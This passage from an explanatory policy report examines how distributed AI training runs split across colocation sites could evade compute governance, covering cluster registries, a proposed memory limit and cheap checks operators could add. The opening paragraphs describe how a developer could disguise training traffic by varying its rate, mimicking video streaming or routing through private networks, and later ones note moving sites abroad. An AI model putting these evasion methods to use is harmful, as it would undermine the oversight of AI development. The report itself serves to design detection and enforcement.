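Rahman rates traffic monitoring lowest because an observer can see only the volume and route of encrypted traffic, and a developer can disguise both. In Rahman's model, a training run on small nodes can exceed 10²⁵ operations with less than 40 Mbps per node, while the average US household connection offers 310 Mbps for downloads and 57 Mbps for uploads. A developer with spare capacity can vary the rate, add pauses or make the traffic resemble video streaming. This doesn't slow training, because the chips keep computing while the data moves. The developer can also hide the route by sending updates through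 private networks and intermediate servers.

The high rating for bandwidth caps against private developers assumes that a government could impose them, which Rahman doubts. A developer with hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware at each site would readily pay for a faster line. Colocation operators would be among the businesses that caps hurt most, because good connections are a large part of what they sell.

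### A register of every cluster above 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute as Rahman, want to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. The agreement they propose would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². To enforce these limits, each country would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a facility declared to an international technical body. They say the political will for this doesn't exist yet.

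A split run would break these rules even if every node were below the limit, because the definition of a cluster covers chips that are in the same place, have fast links between them, or are "networked to perform workloads together". Rahman's 34 nodes would count as one cluster under the last part, so the developer would have no legal loophole and would be relying on secrecy.

The definition could also catch unrelated colocation tenants. One example is three eight-H100 servers "residing in the same building", which, read literally, includes three companies with one server each. Only the landlord could know that the building had passed the limit, so regulators would need to either count by tenant or make the landlord count.

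Governments would be the parties to the agreement, and national laws would have to turn its terms into duties for companies. In a colocation building, those duties would probably include the following:

- a register, due within 120 days and updated at least every 90 days, giving the location, type, number, serial numbers and connections of the chips
- 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, followed by approval from the technical body
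- continuous checks at the site, which could include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network use
- a declaration of the workloads, which in practice would have to come from the tenant.

Scher and colleagues would also have owners move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s into larger monitored facilities and use them remotely. This would empty the 250 kW cages, which hold 192 H100s each. Owners would keep their chips, and governments might compensate them or subsidize their electricity, but a retail operator would lose the tenant unless its own building became one of the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to separate AI chips from other computers, which is awkward in a building shared by many tenants. They accept that this separation may cause more trouble than it saves.

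The draft gives countries 120 days to find everything, but the accompanying plan allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Satellites and electricity data don't help at that size, and the plan relies more on mandatory reporting, compensation, undercover operations and black market monitoring. Operators could shorten the search considerably, because they know which of their cages are dense and busy.

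Confidentiality would be a serious objection. The technical body would have to protect commercial secrets, but it would also pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the US and Chinese governments, so the Chinese government would see an American operator's list of AI tenants. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan. The agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sites that matter to national security, but a company protecting trade secrets might not qualify.

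### Rahman's memory limit

The 2025 draft measures a cluster only by its speed, which leaves an opening. Older chips can be slow but have plenty of memory, and a site with more memory can train a larger model. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips count as 15.8 H100-equivalents, just under the limit, but have 4,000 GB of memory between them. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB. Rahman would therefore require registration of any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. (Rahman also gives 4,000 GB as the point at which clusters would have to register, which conflicts with the proposed limit and looks like a slip.)

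Rahman estimates that the change would cut the largest model that fits on one unregistered node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer would need roughly five times as many nodes to train a model of the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. The extra nodes would require more purchases and more people, which would make the other measures more effective.

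The memory limit looks less useful against colocation tenants, because the 50% increase applies to sites on 100 Mbps connections and a tenant can easily buy 1 Gbps. In Rahman's results for 1 Gbps, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ operations uses 16 nodes of 16 H100s each. Each node has exactly 1,280 GB, so the limit wouldn't affect it. The same is true of the two-node setup for 10²⁴ operations. Rahman's amendment mainly restricts the cheap, memory-rich hardware that suits slow connections.

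An operator couldn't use its power meters to enforce a memory limit either, because power draw is a very poor indicator of memory. It would need to know the chip model and the number of chips in each cage.

### What operators could add at low cost

Operators could help expose a split run without an international agreement and without logging in to a tenant's servers. No published proposal seems to ask colocation operators for the steps below, so they are inferences from the records operators already keep.

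The simplest measure is an inventory of the accelerators in each cage, listing their models, quantities and serial numbers. The tenant could supply it at installation, and the operator could check it whenever its staff handled the equipment. Combined with a chip registry, it would narrow a chip's location from "somewhere near Dallas" to a particular cage.

Operators could also keep meter readings longer. One circuit read every 15 minutes produces about 70,000 readings in two years, which cost almost nothing to store. An investigator who had found one cage could then search old readings for others that behaved the same way. If two cages paused together in Covenant-72B's rhythm and both meters took readings at the same moments, their roughly 160 dips a month would match. Two unrelated cages with the same rhythm would share only about nine by chance. The comparison would fail if the meters recorded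 15-minute averages or took readings at different moments, or if the developer used Google's method.

Operators could ask tenants with accelerators to name their main customers and say whether they train models. To help detect split runs, operators could also ask whether the hardware works on any job together with hardware at other sites. Most tenants could answer these questions on one page.

Thousands of ordinary tenants would object to filling in forms about chips they don't own, but operators could exempt most of the smallest ones automatically. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kW. In Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, the same computing capacity needs about 10 kW. Tenants with less than 10 kW of committed power could therefore skip the question, and larger tenants without accelerators could tick a box saying they have none. The threshold would have to fall as chips improved.

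Some tenants would lie. An operator could catch the crudest lies by comparing the inventory with its meters, since a cage with no declared accelerators shouldn't draw a steady 200 kW from six racks. It couldn't check a claim that the machines were only serving users. Asking would still have some value, because a false answer would give the operator grounds to end the contract and prosecutors a basis for charges, as in Singapore's case against people accused of misleading server suppliers.

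Tenants could also move to countries without reporting rules, and split runs make this easier because the sites don't have to be near one another. The 106 cages need about 26 MW, and London and Hong Kong alone had more than 200 MW vacant in early 2026. If only American operators had to report, a developer could rent all of its space abroad. Chip controls are harder to avoid because the developer still has to get its accelerators into the other country, and many shipments of advanced chips now need a US licence. Scher and colleagues propose going further by refusing chips to any country outside the agreement.

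A government that ran its own split project could order its operators to keep quiet. Rahman concedes that no single measure would defeat a determined state, and would combine chip tracking, informants and inspections with ordinary intelligence work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also recommends several layers of checks, on the chips, around them and among the people who work with them. A colocation operator could help with the checks around the chips, if its government allowed it.
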